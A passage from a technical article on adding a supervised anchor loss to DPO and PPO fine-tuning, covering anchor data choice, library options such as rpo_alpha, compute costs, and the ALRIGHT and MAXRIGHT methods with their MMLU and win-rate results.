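Accuracy does not clearly depend on the weight. The MATH scores are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 test problems and a standard error of about 3 points for the difference between any two scores. The weight has a larger effect on length, as Qwen's solutions more than doubled from the lowest weight to the highest. But training on 20,000 pairs at a weight of 0.1 lengthened them even more, to 1,836 tokens, so the amount of training may matter as much as the weight. No run used a weight of zero, so the table can't show whether the term helped.

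### Which text to use

All the DPO recipes above use the chosen answers as the anchor, probably partly for convenience. DPO already computes the log-probability of every chosen answer, so adding a supervised term takes almost no extra computation, whereas separate text would also have to go through the model. But the chosen answers may not be good enough to imitate, and they may not cover the abilities a developer wants to keep.

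NVIDIA filtered the Nemotron-4 data for quality with a reward model, which can identify pairs in which even the chosen answer is poor. Such a pair can still be useful for DPO, so a developer could keep it in the DPO loss and set its weight in the supervised loss to zero.

Filtering the anchor data for known abilities protects them much more strongly than a random corpus does, but it doesn't improve coverage. With a total weight of 1, an ability found in one document in 10,000 gets an effective weight of about 0.0001 from a random corpus, but 0.2 from a filtered set divided equally among five abilities. A broad corpus weakly protects many abilities that the developer may not have thought to test.

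This favours random pretraining text for general-purpose models and selected examples for models with a short list of tasks, such as Yuan's. The model's 862 earlier fine-tuning examples included routing labels, but its anchor during DPO did not. The DPO run processed 1,440 preference pairs, counting repeats, so including one earlier example for every ten pairs would have added only 144 examples. Yuan did not test this, but it would have put routing labels directly into the loss.

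Demonstrations can also serve as the chosen answers. *NeMo-Aligner* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes self-play fine-tuning alongside DPO. In self-play fine-tuning, each human demonstration is the chosen answer and the model's own attempt is the rejected one. The loss is the same as DPO's, so a developer who wants to keep the demonstrations probable would still need to add a supervised term.

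### Options in training libraries

In TRL, Hugging Face's training library, the weight of the supervised term has been called `rpo_alpha`, and Atla lists its weight as "RPO α". The name is easy to misread because Pang and colleagues call their procedure "Iterative RPO", Liu and colleagues use RPO for their pessimistic version of DPO, and NVIDIA uses it for the loss that matches reward gaps. The only way to tell which one an option refers to is to check the formula in the code.

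Two libraries can also produce different anchors from the same data and weight if their code averages the supervised loss differently. Suppose a batch contains chosen answers of 100 and 900 tokens. Averaging within each answer first counts the two answers equally, so each token in the short one has nine times the weight of a token in the long one. Averaging over all 1,000 tokens counts every token equally, so the long answer gets 90 per cent of the weight.

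Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat offers the pretraining term as an option for PPO. NeMo-Aligner, NVIDIA's library for very large models, follows InstructGPT's three-stage pipeline. For a NeMo-Aligner demonstration run on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, Shen and colleagues list a KL penalty of 0.003 but no pretraining term.

Their timings suggest that the time an anchor adds depends mainly on how much anchor text is used. On the smaller of two hardware configurations, each step took 53.7 seconds, of which 8.5 went on training and most of the rest on generating answers. If anchor text takes as long to process as the same amount of PPO data, adding an equal amount would lengthen the step by about 16 per cent. At InstructGPT's ratio of eight pretraining examples per answer, the step would take a little over twice as long, close to the doubling that OpenAI reported.

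### Adjusting the balance during training

A fixed weight does not keep the two objectives in a fixed balance, since DPO's pull fades as the margin grows. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, proposed two methods that choose between DPO and supervised training at every step. The supervised data are separate demonstrations. ALRIGHT, the simpler method, aims to minimise

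$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$$

which corresponds to an anchor weight of $(1-\lambda)/\lambda$, or 3, 1 and one third for the three values of $\lambda$ that they tested on Llama-3-8B.

ALRIGHT takes a DPO step with probability $\lambda$ and a supervised step otherwise, which on average gives the gradient of this weighted sum. MAXRIGHT instead measures how far each loss is from the best value that training on it alone can reach, multiplies the DPO gap by $\lambda$ and the supervised gap by $1-\lambda$, and trains on the objective with the larger weighted gap. It therefore aims to minimise the larger weighted gap rather than the weighted sum of the losses. If the DPO loss is 0.3 above its best value and the supervised loss is 0.2 above its own, $\lambda = 0.5$ gives weighted gaps of 0.15 and 0.10, so MAXRIGHT takes a DPO step. With $\lambda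 = 0.25$, they are 0.075 and 0.15, so it takes a supervised step.

Fernando and colleagues prove that training on the two objectives sequentially can leave a gap between the combined loss and its minimum that never closes, however long each stage lasts. For ALRIGHT, the expected gap shrinks in proportion to $\log T/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. The proofs assume the model is a softmax over fixed features, which is accurate if training changes only the last layer. The result for sequential training relies on specially constructed datasets, so it does not show that sequential training fails on ordinary ones.

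In the experiments, the preference data were comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, and the demonstrations were GPT-4's answers to general instructions. The researchers measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. They used GPT-4 Turbo to judge how often each model's answers beat those in the preference test set.

| Per cent | $\lambda$ | Sequential | Both losses at every step | ALRIGHT | MAXRIGHT |
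|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.25 | 73.18 | 73.45 | 74.66 | 72.35 |
| MMLU | 0.5 | 72.80 | 73.40 | 72.65 | 73.42 |
| MMLU | 0.75 | 72.68 | 72.29 | 75.50 | 74.24 |
| Win rate | 0.25 | 57.19 | 81.88 | 88.28 | 86.56 |
| Win rate | 0.5 | 65.62 | 84.22 | 85.78 | 86.09 |
| Win rate | 0.75 | 59.38 | 88.42 | 87.34 | 83.75 |

(For sequential training, the values of $\lambda$ stand for different divisions of the training time.)

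Joint training of any kind raised the win rate by 19 to 31 points over sequential training. Choosing objectives adaptively added little, since MAXRIGHT beat ALRIGHT's random choice at only one of the three settings. On MMLU, each method scored below both baselines at one setting, although Fernando and colleagues write that their methods consistently surpass the baselines. ALRIGHT's MMLU score also fell and then rose as $\lambda$ grew, which looks more like variation between runs than an effect of the balance.

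The main advantage of alternating is that it uses fewer computing resources. Computing both losses at every step increased the running time by up to 58 per cent compared with sequential training, while ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT needed little extra time. Fernando and colleagues attribute the greater computational demands of mixing partly to the memory needed for both computations at once. A trainer can reduce that memory by computing one gradient after the other and adding them in a buffer, as PPO-ptx does, but still has to process both sets of data.

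MAXRIGHT's adaptive choice worked better on a smaller model, Pythia-1B, where it came closer than the other methods to the best values of both losses. It first needs estimates of those best values, which require a separate training run for each objective, though a developer can reuse them for every $\lambda$. Comparing both losses at every step also slows training, but comparing them only once every 1,000 steps made the model swing back and forth between the two objectives. Neither method selects $\lambda$, so a developer still has to try several values and test each model on the abilities the anchor is supposed to protect.
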